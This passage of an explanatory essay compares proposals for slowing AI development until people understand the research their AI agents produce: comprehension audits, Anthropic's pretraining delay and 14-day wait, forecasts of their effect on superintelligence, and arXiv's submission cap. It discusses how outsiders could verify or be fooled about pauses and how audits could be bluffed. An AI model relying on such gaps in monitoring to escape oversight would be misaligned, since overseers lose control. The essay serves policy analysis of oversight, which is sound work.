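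Auditing only a random sample of the work keeps the number of audits manageable. If staff would fail audits on a quarter of the company's work, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If they would fail on 5% of it, 90 audits are needed for the same chance. A small number of audits is therefore enough to detect a widespread loss of understanding, but not to find a single piece of research that nobody understands and that turns out to matter.

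Staff could prepare for an audit by studying work they had never understood. The short notice makes this harder, and auditors would look for records showing that somebody understood the work when the company approved it. Bodkin and colleagues also want failures not to affect anyone's job, so that people have less reason to bluff. But a failure could still delay a product launch, and coworkers might pressure each other even if managers did not.

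The auditors have to understand the research too, and few people outside the leading companies could. They would need long training inside the company, which might make them reluctant to fail people they know, so Bodkin and colleagues recommend rotating them. No company has tried such audits yet. The audits might also help with work they don't cover. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

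### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

A company can also slow down without measuring what people understand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to develop AI safely. On 30 November, he announced two steps to slow development.

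The first is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wants to use the time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident led to the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

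The second step is an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much time these measures would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how long the measures would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Both assume that companies keep to the waiting period for as long as rapid progress lasts.

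| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | About 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The wait gains so little because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The later milestones are delayed by more than one wait, presumably because each late model also makes its successor late. Lifland expects the six-week training delay to delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the forecasting model underestimates this slightly. These numbers are very uncertain, and the two sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so they don't confirm each other. But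 they would have to be too low by a large factor for a 14-day wait to gain the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in an earlier essay.

Critics draw different conclusions from this. Lifland welcomes waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would prefer a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that companies should stop altogether, and compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a cliff.

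Outsiders also can't easily tell whether Anthropic is slowing down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked how anyone could distinguish the delay from a normal gap between training runs. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, which is plausible but a weak safeguard. Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. They could check when training started and which model the researchers used, but they would have to decide what counts as research "aimed at" greater capabilities. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that outside monitoring works in banking only because governments can impose serious penalties, and evaluators invited by a company have no such power.

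Neither step requires human understanding. During the 14 days, Anthropic's staff could study the new model closely or do other work. Meanwhile, the previous model can keep producing research faster than people can read it. The wait limits which model does the research, but it doesn't limit how much research the company accepts without understanding it.

### Capping papers instead of models

arXiv, a site where scientists post papers, often before peer review, has tried a much simpler limit. In October 2026 it began to allow each submitter only two papers a month. Total submissions still rose, from 40,363 in September to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education. The cap leaves plenty of room for this, because about 21,000 people submitting two papers each could produce the October total. Like DataFusion's cap on open pull requests, it restrains a few very productive people more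 than it restrains the total.

As with STOC's limit on papers, submissions to arXiv might have grown faster without the cap. arXiv can enforce the cap by counting papers, which is an advantage over Anthropic's measures. But an author can submit two papers a month without understanding either.

| Limit | What it limits | Who can check it | Does it produce understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension audits | Releases based on research that staff can't explain | Auditors with inside access | Probably, if the audits are thorough |
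| 14-day wait | Use of the newest model for capabilities research | Employees and evaluators with inside access | Only if staff use the time to study |
| Six-week training delay | When pretraining of the next model starts | Employees and evaluators with inside access | Only if staff use the time to study |
| arXiv's cap | Papers per submitter | arXiv | No |

Bodkin and colleagues note that no existing proposal for slowing AI development makes progress conditional on evidence that the responsible people understand their work. A waiting period could fairly easily include this condition if it lasted until staff had passed an audit on how they trained and tested the new model, instead of ending automatically after 14 days. If the agents' work became harder to understand, the wait would grow longer without a new rule. The company would have a strong reason to want lenient auditors, so someone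 else would have to choose them.
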